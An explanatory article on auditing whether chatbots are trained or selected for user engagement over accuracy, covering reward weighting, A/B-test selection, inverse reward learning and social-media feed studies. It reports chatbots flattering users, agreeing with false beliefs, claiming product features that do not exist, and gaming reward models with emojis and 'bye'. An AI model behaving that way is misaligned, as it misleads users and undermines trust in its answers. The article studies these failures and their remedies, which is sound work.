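# How to tell whether a generative model's outputs are shaped by engagement rather than accuracy

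## What it means for a model to serve engagement rather than accuracy

Generative AI models, such as those behind ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, write text in response to what a person types. The companies that build them keep adjusting them, partly based on what users do, such as which answers they give a thumbs-up, which of two answers they pick, and whether they come back the next day. An engagement objective is a target based on such behaviour, used to train a model or to choose which version to release. An accuracy objective scores whether an answer is true and supported by its sources. The two often reward the same answers, since people like correct ones, but sometimes they don't, and it is hard to tell when that happens.

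Suppose someone asks a chatbot whether reheated rice can make them ill. It might answer, "It can, but the reheating isn't the problem. Some bacteria survive cooking as spores, multiply while the rice stands at room temperature, and leave a toxin that heat doesn't destroy. Cool it quickly and keep it in the fridge." Or it might answer, "I'm so glad you asked, most people never think to! Reheating rice can turn it toxic, and it puts people in hospital. Takeaways know this and sell it to you anyway."

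An auditor who sees only the livelier answer can tell that it gets the cause wrong and that it flatters, alarms and accuses, but not whether anybody trained the model for clicks. The model may have learned the breathless tone from web pages about rice, or it may be matching a chatty tone requested in the operator's hidden instructions or set by the user's earlier messages. Models also choose their words with some randomness, so the same question might get the plain answer a minute later. Thousands of users may also have rewarded answers like this one.

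### How a chatbot is made

A company first pretrains a neural network to predict the next word across a vast body of text. The resulting base model can continue almost any kind of writing. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the next two steps. The company fine-tunes the base model on example answers written by people or existing models. It then uses reinforcement learning, in which the model writes answers to a prompt, the training system gives each answer a score, called a reward signal, and an update makes high-scoring answers more likely.

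In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the scores come from a reward model, a separate model that predicts human ratings. It usually follows the Bradley-Terry model, which gives each answer a score *r* and puts the chance that a rater prefers answer A to answer B at 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). Equal scores mean a 50% chance, and a one-point lead means about 73%. Whether an answer is true affects its score only as far as raters notice and care. Companies therefore combine several reward signals with weights. OpenAI's signals cover whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, consistent with its written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. A real chatbot thus rarely has one objective, and the practical question is how much each one influences its answers.

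The company then tests the candidate model on fixed sets of questions, runs safety checks and has staff try it out. If the model passes, the company runs an A/B test in which randomly chosen users get the new version while others keep the old one, and compares the two groups' behaviour before deciding whether to release it.

User behaviour can enter this process directly, through the reward in training, or less directly, through the example answers. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes how Meta trained a reward model to predict whether a user would put a heart on a reply, and added its score to those for helpfulness and safety. OpenAI added a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then withdrew the update within days because the model flattered users. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan and colleagues,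 2026) describes how Meta built chatbots that play characters on Instagram and WhatsApp. Meta used predictions of thumbs-ups and of continued conversation to help choose which generated replies would serve as examples for further fine-tuning.

Engagement can also shape a model through the choice of which version to release. A company could train only for correctness and still release the candidate that users return to most. *A/B testing could lead LLMs to retain users*, a post on the forum LessWrong, compares this to evolution: if only the updates that raise retention survive, habits that retain users will accumulate even if training never rewarded them. The post concedes that the pressure is weak, since each test yields a single yes or no, and doubts that it has shaped models much so far. The effect may be stronger at a company that relies heavily on such tests. Nie and colleagues ran week-long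 tests for every model update and every promising change to the training recipe, with two engagement measures as the main criteria for success. They also chose their reinforcement learning algorithm this way, after one candidate beat another by 1.52% on how regularly people used the product.

An auditor who searches only for click data can miss an engagement target. Most of the reward for Meta's characters came from paid annotators, whom the company asked to rank replies by how engaging they were. Meta collected those rankings to predict user behaviour. User behaviour can also change what people see without changing the model that writes the answer. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5* describes a router that chooses which of several models will respond. OpenAI trains it continuously on when users switch models, which responses they prefer, and measured correctness.

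### What user signals record

User signals are feedback from a product's ordinary users rather than from paid annotators. These signals measure quite different things.

| Signal | What it records | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Thumbs up or down | A verdict on one answer, usually soon after reading it | Whether the user judged the facts or the tone |
| Heart reaction | Warmth towards a reply, often at the end of a chat | What everyone else thought: in Han and colleagues' data about 0.1% of messages got a heart |
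| Choice between two answers | Which one a user prefers side by side | Whether either is right |
| Continuing the chat | Another message within a set time (ten minutes for Nie and colleagues) | Whether the user is absorbed or still lacks an answer |
| Session length | Time spent or messages sent | The same |
| Return visits | Use again the next day, week or month | Whether usefulness, habit or attachment brought the user back |
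| Purchases | A new or renewed subscription | Which answers, if any, led to it |

None of these measures truth, and the person asking about rice usually can't check the answer. Han and colleagues read through replies that had earned hearts and found some factual answers, or at least answers that users took to be correct. But the reward model they trained on those hearts was poor at telling factual from non-factual replies, and they judged it useful only for tone and style.

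Slower signals, such as return visits, are more likely to track usefulness, because a user hurt by bad advice may not come back. OpenAI makes roughly this case in *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025). The company says it does not measure success by time spent or clicks, but it does "pay attention to" whether people return daily, weekly or monthly, which it takes as a sign that the product is useful. Return visits are still user behaviour, and they become an engagement objective if OpenAI uses them to train or select models. Its wording doesn't make clear whether it does.

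Recommender systems, which choose what appears in a social media feed or video app, used signals like these long before chatbots did. They rank existing items by predicted clicks, likes or viewing time. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025), which describes one such system, reports that training on user feedback raised time in the app by 0.299% and watch time by 0.610% in live tests. A recommender can rank a lurid article on food safety above a sober one, but it can't change the text of either. A generative model writes the text, so user signals can affect its emphasis, wording and factual claims. An auditor can compare the posts people saw in a feed with the ones the ranking passed over, but to see what other answer a chatbot might have given, she has to query it again.

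### Arousal, negative tone, outrage and sycophancy

The livelier rice answer mixes several traits that an audit has to count separately. One is arousal, or how emotionally activating a text is, whether the emotion is pleasant or not. *NRC VAD Lexicon v2* (Mohammad, 2025) provides human ratings of arousal for some 55,000 English words and phrases, separately from ratings of how positive or negative they are. Its instructions to raters gave "party" as an example of a positive and active word, "flower" as positive and inactive, "murderer" as negative and active, and "negligent" as negative and inactive. "Leftover rice makes the most amazing fried rice, try it tonight!" is high in arousal and cheerful in tone. "Unfortunately, rice that stood out overnight belongs in the bin" is negative in tone, low in arousal and free of error.

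Outrage content expresses or provokes moral anger, usually at a person or group. "Takeaways know this and sell it to you anyway" qualifies because it gives readers someone to blame. *Misinformation exploits outrage to spread online* (McLoughlin, Brady et al., 2024) defines outrage as a mixture of anger and disgust at a perceived moral transgression. It notes that people can express outrage for reasons that don't depend on accuracy, such as showing loyalty to a political group. Outrage doesn't prove a claim false, though. The paper's experiments used both true and false headlines in the high-outrage and low-outrage groups.

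Sycophancy is agreeing with, praising or validating a user more than the facts warrant. For example, a user writes, "I leave rice out overnight and reheat it till it steams, which kills everything," and the chatbot gives a calm, pleasant but dangerous reply, "Exactly, steaming hot is all you need." According to *The Social Sycophancy Scale* (2026), the popular definition in research covers cases like this, where a model matches the user's beliefs at the expense of the truth. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) treats praise as a separate behaviour, and *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) notes that a model can do either without the other. Most of the excess praise in the latter study was for things users had produced, and a test of agreement alone would miss it.

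The number of replies classed as sycophantic depends on the definition. *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy* (Li, Barry and colleagues, 2026) proposes that a reply is sycophantic only if the user has given a cue (a belief, a preference, a self-image), the reply shifts towards it, and the shift damages the reply's grounding in evidence, its caveats or its willingness to correct. The steaming-rice reply meets all three conditions. Warmth alone doesn't count, so "I'm so glad you asked, most people never think to!" probably meets none, since the user had asked a neutral question, though a tally of flattering phrases would include it. Li and colleagues have so far tried their definition on only 48 items.

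Emotional language is sometimes accurate. Someone who writes that the carbon monoxide alarm is sounding and the whole family has a headache needs to read "get everyone outside now". A measured paragraph on possible causes would understate the danger. Similarly, a truthful account of how cigarette makers hid the evidence on cancer will make many readers angry. A sentiment audit, which systematically measures emotional tone across many outputs, therefore needs a baseline, such as answers to the same questions from experts or an earlier version of the model. Without one, auditors would count the carbon monoxide warning as a failure.

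An earlier version of a model is useful as a baseline only if someone kept it. Drift is a change in a model's typical answers between versions or over time, and it can happen while the model's name stays the same. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* record that on 28 May 2026 the company changed the style of GPT-5.5 Instant and announced the retirement of two older models. An auditor who tested "GPT-5.5 Instant" in April and again in June therefore tested two different versions.

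### Trait, cause and harm

Public arguments about chatbots tend to conflate three claims that can each be true without the others: that a model's answers have some trait, that an engagement objective caused the trait, and that the trait harms users.

One answer about rice is very weak evidence that a model has a trait. To show that it does, researchers need to ask many questions several times each, score the answers with a rule that different raters apply consistently, and compare the scores with a baseline.

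Showing that an engagement objective causes a behavior requires comparing models that differ only in that objective. Han and colleagues trained three versions of a model, keeping the reward weights on helpfulness and safety the same and setting the weight on predicted hearts to 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Tone grew more positive with the heart reward, so it is fair to name the reward as the cause in that system. A high score on a flattery test can't identify the cause. *Gotta Catch them all* (2026) argues that two models with the same sycophancy score may fail for different reasons, and lists deference to authority, uncertainty and avoidance of conflict among the candidates. Paid annotators who enjoy compliments could also teach a model to flatter, without any user signal in training.

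Showing that engagement-shaped answers harm people requires evidence that users who received them ended up with more false beliefs, worse decisions or worse health than comparable users who didn't. Text analysis can't establish this, and neither can thumbs ratings or return visits, because people can like what hurts them. Harm can also occur without an engagement objective. If a model learned a wrong answer about rice from a bad web page, the person who eats the rice gets just as ill. An engagement objective may also change a model's outputs without causing harm, as when the heart reward at Meta produced more exclamation marks.

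### What an auditor may have to work with

An auditor with only public access can type questions and read the answers, which researchers call black-box access. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) argues that every audit needs at least this much access, because it yields evidence about the actual system and the same procedure works on any model. It is enough to measure a trait at the time of the audit.

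An evaluator can repeat a test and measure drift by using fixed model versions, which are dated copies that the company promises not to change. But companies mostly offer these to software developers, and the consumer chatbot changes far more often, so she may not be testing the product that most people use.

Training records are the most direct evidence of what shaped a model's outputs. They include the reward signals and their weights, the training data and the results of A/B tests. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) calls access to such information "outside-the-box". *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) would add meeting notes and decision logs. If a company picked a version of the model because users came back to it, these documents may record that choice, but the training code will not.

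White-box access means access to a model's weights and its activations as it runs, and the ability to retrain it. An auditor can then compare the internals of two versions or look for the mechanisms that produce a behaviour, but the weights don't directly show which reward shaped them. *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026) counts training data and configuration as part of white-box access, whereas *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* notes that white-box access typically leaves out the training data. If a company promises white-box access, an auditor should ask whether it includes the training records.

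The company that developed a model typically has full access to it. A business that deploys another company's model has logs and hidden instructions but not the weights. It could at least check whether its own instructions asked for a chatty tone. An outside regulator can typically only prompt the model and read its outputs at first, and depends on the company for further access.

European law may change that. On 31 August 2026 the European Commission designated ChatGPT a very large online search engine under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online platforms. Out-Law News reported in *ChatGPT designated as ‘very large online search engine’ in the EU* that ChatGPT is the first generative AI service in the act's strictest tier. OpenAI has until January 2027 to comply. Search Engine Journal lists duties that include an independent audit at least once a year and data access for regulators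 and vetted researchers. It is not yet clear how much of the training records this access will cover. Vermeulen and Lemoine (2026), in *What ChatGPT’s DSA Designation Means for OpenAI and the EU*, expect many of the questions the designation raises to be answered only as the Commission's supervision unfolds.

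## Why rewards based on user behaviour change what a model says

The weights on the reward signals would be among the most useful numbers in a company's training records. A company can keep all its accuracy checks, add one reward signal based on user behaviour, and end up with a model that answers the same question differently. A short formula shows how large the difference can be.

### The reward formula

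Suppose a company scores each answer for accuracy and for engagement, then adds the two scores with weights:

r(y) = w_a × accuracy(y) + w_e × engagement(y)

Here y is one possible answer to a prompt, and r(y) is its total reward. The company chooses w_a, the weight on accuracy, and w_e, the weight on engagement.

If training only raised the reward r, the model could collapse onto a few high-scoring answers, including ones that score well because the reward model makes mistakes. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the usual safeguard, a penalty for moving away from the starting model. The penalty is the Kullback-Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far the trained model's probabilities are from the starting model's, multiplied by β, a positive number the company sets. Training then aims to maximise the average reward minus this penalty.

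This problem has an exact solution, which *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens* (2026) derives. Setting the derivative to zero, with the probabilities still summing to one, gives log(p(y)/p0(y)) = r(y)/β plus a constant. In other words:

p(y) = p0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) / Z

In this formula, p0(y) is the probability that the starting model gives answer y, and p(y) is the probability after training. exp(x) means e^x, where e is about 2.718. Z is the sum of p0(y) × exp(r(y)/β) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. The smaller β is, the further the reward can move the model from where it started. Real training only approximates this solution. The formula is the same whether the reward comes from human preferences or from an automatic check of correctness.

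In a simplified version of the rice question, the model can give only two answers. Answer A is calm and accurate, with a starting probability of 70%, an accuracy score of 1.0 and an engagement score of 0.4. Answer B is stirring but less accurate, with a starting probability of 30%, an accuracy score of 0.6 and an engagement score of 0.9. We set w_a = 1 and β = 0.5, and vary the weight on engagement.

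| w_e | Reward for A | Reward for B | B's share after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.6 | 16% |
| 1 | 1.4 | 1.5 | 34% |
| 2 | 1.8 | 2.4 | 59% |

For the middle row, A gets 0.7 × exp(1.4/0.5), or about 11.5, and B gets 0.3 × exp(1.5/0.5), or about 6.0. B's share is 6.0 out of 17.5. Each extra unit of w_e multiplies the odds of B by e, even though the weight on accuracy stays the same.

In the middle row, the engagement term doubles B, from the 16% that accuracy training alone would have produced to 34%. An auditor who only compares the model before and after training could miss this, because she would see B rise only from 30% to 34%. She also needs to know β, because lowering it from 0.5 to 0.1 with w_e still at 1 raises B to 54%.

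The same principle applies to real chatbots, which have far more than two possible answers. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) proves that training makes a trait more common exactly when answers with the trait have a higher average exp(r/β) than answers without it. (The paper's β is the inverse of the one used here, so a large β there means strong pressure from the reward.) The shift also depends on how evenly the starting model's probability is split between answers. If the model never writes answer B, the probability of B stays at zero whatever the reward, because training only multiplies the starting probability.

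They also checked how often actual reward models favour agreement with a mistaken user. They took factual questions, added a user's wrong suggestion or an objection such as "Are you sure?", and generated 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the user. On roughly 30–40% of prompts, publicly available reward models gave the agreeing replies a higher average score. Picking the top-scoring of several replies then made agreement more common on those prompts and less common on the rest. Optimisation therefore amplifies whichever kind of reply the reward favours on a given prompt, which isn't always flattery.

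OpenAI believes that the changes in its April 2025 update to GPT-4o, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, together weakened the main reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check. When rewards are combined in a weighted sum, adding a new term can reduce the influence of the existing terms even if their weights stay the same.

### Selection by A/B test

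Now suppose the company never rewards engagement in training (w_e = 0). B's share should be about 16%, but training involves some chance, and five candidate versions give answer B 10%, 13%, 16%, 19% and 22% of the time. Their average engagement scores run from 0.45 to 0.51. If an A/B test measures engagement without error and the company releases the winner, users get the 22% version. If the company builds the next five candidates from that version, and they scatter just as widely around it, the second winner gives answer B 28% of the time. A third round raises the share to 34%, the same as training with an engagement weight of 1.

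The resemblance holds beyond these numbers. Shapira and colleagues show that choosing the top-scoring of N answers multiplies an answer's probability by N × U^(N−1), where U is the fraction of answers that score no higher. With N = 5, the probability of an answer at the very top is multiplied by 5, and that of one in the middle by about 0.3. The same arithmetic applies to choosing among versions of a model. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) compared picking the best of N answers with reweighting by the exponential formula and found that true quality grew with the amount of comparison data in the same way under both.

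Zhu, Smyth and colleagues (2026) report in *SAGE* how their company, Slingshot AI, revised the hidden instructions of its mental-health chatbot, Ash, over eight rounds. In each round, AI agents studied recent conversations and wrote up to three new sets of instructions. Clinical experts reviewed them, users tried them for about 48 hours, and the company kept whichever set most raised the share of users who came back the next day. In one round, no new set beat the existing instructions, so the company kept those. The estimated gain over all eight rounds was 13%. The agents wrote the instructions with retention as a goal, so the process was more directed than selecting among chance differences produced by training. But it changed no model weights, so an auditor who looked only at training data would miss the changes.

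Such tests are noisy, which limits how much selection can do. Only two of the eight rounds gave a conclusive result on their own. Chaining the winners' measured gains gives 29%, more than twice the corrected figure, because the biggest measured gain in any round is partly luck. *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops* (2026) shows that if the candidates are on average slightly worse than the current version and the test is too small to detect this, true performance falls from round to round while every accepted change shows a measured gain. A long record of winning A/B tests therefore proves that a company was selecting for engagement, but it doesn't prove that engagement increased.

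A test can also mislead because users adapt. *When Both Sides Adapt* (2026) points out that what people type depends on how the model answered them before, so two versions soon receive different prompts. A version can win by drawing out prompts on which it scores well, without answering any particular prompt better. Discarding the early data may not help and can make the problem worse. But some real improvements show up only after users discover what a new version can do.

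Selection by users can also happen outside the company, on public leaderboards where visitors vote between two models' answers. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) notes that developers typically finish with several variants of similar overall quality, and that a clear lead in these votes can decide which one they choose. For its GPT-4o update, OpenAI relied on its own A/B test. Some expert testers had said that the model "felt" slightly off, but the company launched it because users in the test liked it.

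### Why engagement and accuracy come apart

Rewards based on user behaviour can be harmful because people don't always engage most with accurate answers. One reason is that they can't check many of the claims they read. Shapira and colleagues also conjecture, but didn't test, that models become more sycophantic when the people rating the answers asked the questions themselves than when they judge answers to other people's questions. If the rater also asked the question, a misconception in it may carry over into the rating.

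The timing of feedback is another problem. Someone who reads that steaming-hot rice is always safe can give a thumbs-up tonight, be ill tomorrow and may not go back to change the rating. Nie and colleagues found subtler effects of timing in Meta's data. Users often gave no thumbs-up to a character's clarifying question but gave one to the concrete answer that followed, so a model trained to predict thumbs-ups scored verbose answers higher than clarifying questions. Users also tended to give a thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where pleasantries such as "have a good night" are common.

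People often do things they would rather not do. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) gives the example of a party guest who has eaten nearly a whole bowl of potato chips. Her host may conclude that she loves them and refill the bowl, while she is hoping he will move it out of reach. He would have been right to refill the bowl if it had held salad.

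Their mathematical model describes a user going through posts or videos one at a time. Each is worth v to her on average, and the time it takes is worth W elsewhere. After each item, she still wants another with probability q. But with probability p, an item pulls her on to the next one whether she wants it or not, a property they call "moreishness". Her expected session length T and net benefit S are:

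T = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

S = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

If S would be negative, she doesn't visit at all. Take v = 2, W = 1, q = 0.8 and p = 0. She looks at five items and gains 5. If the platform makes its content more rewarding, raising q to 0.83, she looks at six items and gains 6. If it leaves q at 0.8 and makes the content more moreish, raising p to 0.5, she also looks at six items but gains only 4. The platform records six items in both cases. If it keeps raising p, sessions lengthen until they reach ten items, when her gain is zero. Raising p any further makes her quit.

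In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, a platform with no profit motive tries to make its users happy but fails because it assumes that what they do is what they want. The researchers had feeds in mind, but a company that judges its chatbot by message counts has the same problem, because it can't tell from the counts alone whether users are getting what they want.

This problem is an instance of Goodhart's law. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (2026) recounts Goodhart's observation that statistical regularities in monetary policy tended to collapse once policymakers used them for control. Strathern later said more generally that a measure stops measuring well once people aim at it.

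*Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (2023) uses geometry to explain why accuracy may start to fall only late in training. All the ways a model could behave can be represented as points inside a many-sided solid, with one direction that raises engagement fastest and another that raises accuracy fastest. If the two directions are close, a step towards engagement also improves accuracy. Eventually the model reaches a wall of the solid and can move only along it, and the direction along the wall that still raises engagement may lower accuracy. A company that sees accuracy rise early in training therefore can't assume that it will keep rising.

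Goodhart's law applies even to a company that wants only engagement, because the reward model only approximates what users do. Nie and colleagues' reward model scored the twelfth version of Meta's characters above its predecessor on 70.7% of user prompts, compared with 50–65% for a typical successful version. But in the live test, the measure of how much active users engaged fell by 2.9%, and emoji use had risen sharply. Han and colleagues saw a similar effect when they rewarded a model for the heart reactions its messages were predicted to get from users. Messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely as average to get a heart, and under the strongest heart reward the model used the word about four times as often as before, sometimes in reply to people who weren't leaving.

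### The case for using user signals

There are still good arguments for relying on user signals, including one from Kleinberg and colleagues' model. In the model, impulse can prolong a visit, but users decide whether to visit by considering what they expect to gain overall. Return visits should therefore track benefit better than session length does. But they don't guarantee much benefit, because a user keeps coming back as long as she expects any gain, even if it is far less than she could get. The model also assumes that she can estimate that gain, which she can't do if she never finds out that a chatbot misled her.

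Zhu and colleagues give two reasons for using next-day return as a target for Ash. Earlier research on the app's users found that those who engaged more also improved more on the PHQ-9, a standard depression questionnaire. They also argue that a chatbot can't help people who abandon it after a day, and that nobody can measure whether it would have helped them. The second argument is sound, but the first is weaker than it looks, because people who are getting better may find it easier to keep using an app.

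User data can also expose failures that annotators miss. Han and colleagues argue that annotators follow guidelines written by researchers, whose priorities may differ from users'. Nie and colleagues found in live traffic that their characters often answered Hindi speakers in English. After they built training examples from those failures, the error rate on a set of hard cases fell from 75% to 1.5%. OpenAI makes the more modest point that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong.

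These examples make a better case for reading user feedback than for rewarding it. Meta's engineers found out what had gone wrong in Hindi and wrote a fix with a clear standard of success. Rewarding thumbs-ups skips that step and reinforces whatever earns them, whether for good reasons or bad ones.

### Changing the reward

Some proposed remedies replace the engagement score in the formula with a better one, others add or strengthen other terms, and others limit how much engagement can count.

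Hindsight ratings address the timing problem by asking raters to judge a response after they have seen its consequences. Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *RLHS*, tested this with chatbots that recommended products, restaurants and courses. Waiting for real consequences would be slow and sometimes unethical, so they used a second language model to simulate what happened after the user's choice and showed raters that outcome before they gave a rating. They also measured the true benefit to the user. A purchase that failed the user's requirement scored −1, no purchase scored 0, and a suitable purchase scored higher the closer its price was to that of the cheapest suitable option.

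Training a shopping chatbot on immediate ratings raised satisfaction but pushed true benefit below zero, partly because the chatbot learned to claim features that products lacked. Training on hindsight ratings, given after a simulated outcome, raised both. The hindsight-trained chatbot also did better on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, despite having trained only on shopping. The method works even if the simulator is somewhat wrong, as long as the chatbot's reply can't influence the simulator's errors, because then raising false hopes doesn't increase the chatbot's reward. The main caveats are that the chatbots were small models (7 and 8 billion parameters) and that another language model did most of the rating, though a study with human participants gave results in the same direction.

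Long-term satisfaction is a looser version of the same idea. OpenAI said in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and would instead "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction", but it didn't explain in the post how it would measure that. One difficulty is that whether someone comes back next week depends on much besides any single reply. Han and colleagues warn that retention is hard to predict from a model's responses for similar reasons. They chose hearts partly because users who gave more of them on their first day were more likely to stay, but hearts are still a short-term signal.

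Surveys can ask users what they prefer on reflection. A company could ask a random sample of users, a week later, whether an answer turned out to be right or whether they regret the time they spent. Kleinberg and colleagues argue that even a small amount of this data can help a platform work out whether users value its content or just find it hard to resist. However, many people don't respond, and those who do may be unusual. Zhu and colleagues gave this as their reason for optimising next-day return instead of depression scores. Surveys also miss errors that users haven't noticed, because a user who still believes a false answer will report that it was excellent.

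A factuality reward scores an answer's claims against sources, which amounts to raising w_a. In the worked example with w_e = 2, the company would have to raise w_a from 1 to 2.5 to bring answer B back to its starting 30%, and to 3.5 to reach the 16% that accuracy training alone would have given. The reward can act only on what the checker measures, so if the checker measures only individual claims, an answer can pass and still alarm the reader through what it emphasises and leaves out.

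Shapira and colleagues propose a more targeted correction that subtracts a penalty from the reward for any answer that agrees with a user's false belief. They derive the smallest penalty that stops training from making such agreement more common. If answer B were the agreeing answer in the example with w_e = 2, the penalty would be 0.6, equal to B's lead in reward. This leaves the rest of the reward unchanged, but it requires a reliable detector of agreement, and training for higher reward may teach the model to agree in ways the detector misses. They didn't train a model with the penalty, though they cite earlier work in which a similar one reduced sycophancy when used to choose among answers.

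The simplest remedy is to cap the weight of user signals, though Han and colleagues' experiment shows that this gives up some engagement. With helpfulness weighted at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, a heart weight of 0.1 raised the rate of hearts in a live test by 9.7% and lowered the helpfulness score by about 4%. A weight of 0.3 raised hearts by 28% and lowered helpfulness by 16%. (Meta applied each reward to its own set of prompts, so the formula above only roughly describes its training.) Nie and colleagues went further and kept predictions of user behaviour out of reinforcement learning altogether. After their twelfth version failed, they also decided that the reward model shouldn't score a new version above the old one on more than 65% of prompts. The next three versions stayed within that limit, and engagement gains returned. These results suggest that the limit helps prevent overfitting and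 so protects engagement, but it doesn't protect accuracy.

A cap in training doesn't limit selection for engagement afterwards. For that, a company needs a gate, a test that a candidate must pass before anyone looks at its engagement numbers. Zhu and colleagues barred any instructions that did worse than the current ones on safety or sycophancy checks, however many users they brought back. After its rollback, OpenAI said it would treat problems such as hallucination and deception as grounds to block a launch even when A/B results look good. Unlike a weight, a gate doesn't let higher engagement make up for a failed check, but like the factuality reward it catches only what somebody thought to measure.

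### Why behaviour doesn't reveal the reward

An auditor can't use the formula to work out what reward a model was trained on just from how often it gives each answer, because different training setups can produce the same frequencies. Suppose a model gives answer B 34% of the time. The reward could have included an engagement weight of 1. The model could also have been trained for accuracy alone, if it gave answer B 54% of the time before that training. Or the company could have used no engagement data, but its annotators found the stirring answer slightly more convincing and scored it 0.1 higher.

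*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) treats the starting model as a prior belief, the reward as evidence, and the trained model as the updated belief. On this view, we can't tell how strongly the reward shaped the trained model's outputs without knowing what the starting model would have said.

Even if the auditor knows the starting model and β, they can work out only that B's reward is 0.1 higher than A's, not how the company weighted accuracy and engagement. Weights of 1 on accuracy and 1 on engagement produce that gap, but so do weights of 2 and 1.8, or 0 and 0.2, which would mean the company didn't reward accuracy at all.

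Researchers in inverse reinforcement learning, which tries to infer rewards from behaviour, have studied this problem for decades. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls the task ill-posed because different rewards can lead to the same best behaviour. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, describe exactly how much remains unknown when an agent chooses partly at random. With n situations and k possible actions in each, the reward consists of n × k numbers. Because the probabilities of the actions in each situation must add up to one, perfect knowledge of behaviour gives only n × (k − 1) numbers, which leaves n undetermined.

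Behaviour alone doesn't reveal the long-run value of being in each situation, so it can't separate reward now from reward expected later. A chatbot might end every reply with a question because annotators liked the question, or because the question kept people talking and the longer chat earned the reward. *Learning from Failures* (2025) extends this point to language models, where infinitely many reward functions can account for the same outputs.

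According to *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022), researchers commonly reduce this ambiguity by adding assumptions until only one reward fits, but the conclusion is only as good as the assumptions. Cao and colleagues prove a more useful result, that observing the same agent in sufficiently different environments can determine its reward up to a constant. An auditor could try to imitate this by varying the prompts so that the most accurate answer is not the most engaging one. But the proof requires the reward to stay the same, and a company that keeps updating its chatbot may change the reward between tests.

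## What social media feeds show about ranking by engagement

Social media feeds are easier to audit than chatbots because the posts a ranking left out are still available to compare with the ones it showed. Researchers have made such comparisons on several platforms, and some have also run experiments that changed what thousands of people saw for weeks or months. Much of the apparent disagreement between these studies arises because some test whether ranking by engagement changes what people see, while others test whether seeing different posts affects them.

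### What people share

The older evidence is observational. Rathje, Van Bavel and van der Linden (2021), in *Out-group animosity drives engagement on social media*, collected 2,730,215 Facebook posts and tweets from American news outlets and members of Congress. In each post, they counted emotional words and words that referred to either political side, such as "leftist" or a politician's name. They then estimated how the number of shares varied with each kind of word, adjusting for factors such as the account's follower count and whether the post had a picture.

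Posts that mentioned only the opposing side got about 2.3 times as many shares as posts that mentioned only the account's own side. Each word about opponents was associated with 67% more shares, compared with 14% for a negative word and 10% for a word that was both moral and emotional. Positive words were associated with slightly fewer shares. On Facebook, each word about opponents was associated with about twice as many "angry" reactions.

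The counts include all mentions of opponents, hostile or not. One of the most shared posts from a liberal outlet, for example, announced that Donald Trump had been impeached. What predicts engagement also changes with events. *Ingroup solidarity drives social media engagement after political crises* found that hostility to the other side was ordinarily the best predictor, but solidarity with one's own side became much more predictive just after the attempt on Trump's life and Joe Biden's withdrawal from the presidential race in July 2024.

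Share counts alone don't show what an algorithm does. Suppose a post attacking the other party gets 200 shares and a post praising its own gets 100. The algorithm may have shown each post to 10,000 people, 2% of whom shared the attack and 1% the praise. Or people may have shared both posts at the same 1% rate, but the algorithm showed the attack to twice as many of them. The difference may also come from whom people chose to follow, if the attack was posted by an account whose followers share almost anything. Rathje and colleagues could not distinguish between these explanations, and they call the algorithms' contribution unclear.

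### One user, two feeds

In *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*, Milli, Carroll and colleagues (2025) compared two feeds for the same person at the same moment to separate the algorithm's effects from those of its users. They recruited 806 American users of Twitter (now X) in February 2023. At about that time, Twitter's algorithm ranked tweets by predicting ten kinds of engagement, including replies, retweets and staying on a tweet for at least two minutes.

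Each participant installed a browser extension that recorded the first ten tweets the algorithm would have shown, while covering the page so that the participant didn't see them early. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from the accounts that person followed. This second list, the chronological baseline, approximates what users would see from the accounts they chose if Twitter didn't rank tweets. Milli and colleagues' 2023 preprint reports that on average only 2.35 of the ten tweets appeared in both lists.

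Participants then judged all the tweets from both lists in random order. They rated the author's emotions and their own. For political tweets, they also noted whether the author attacked the other side and how the tweet made them feel about each side. Finally, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance, which made it harder to select flattering results afterwards.

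| Outcome | Engagement feed compared with chronological feed |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by authors | +0.47 SD |
| Anger expressed by authors, political tweets only | +0.75 SD |
| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 SD |
| Strength of political leaning | +0.24 SD |
| Anger felt by readers | +0.27 SD |
| Readers' feelings about the other side | −0.17 SD |
| Readers' feelings about their own side | +0.08 SD |
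| Readers wanted tweets like this | +0.06 SD |
| Readers wanted tweets like this, political tweets only | −0.18 SD |

These effects are in standard deviations (SD), which here measure how much chronological feeds varied between users. If feeds follow a bell curve, a rise of 0.47 SD makes a typical feed angrier than about 68% of chronological feeds.

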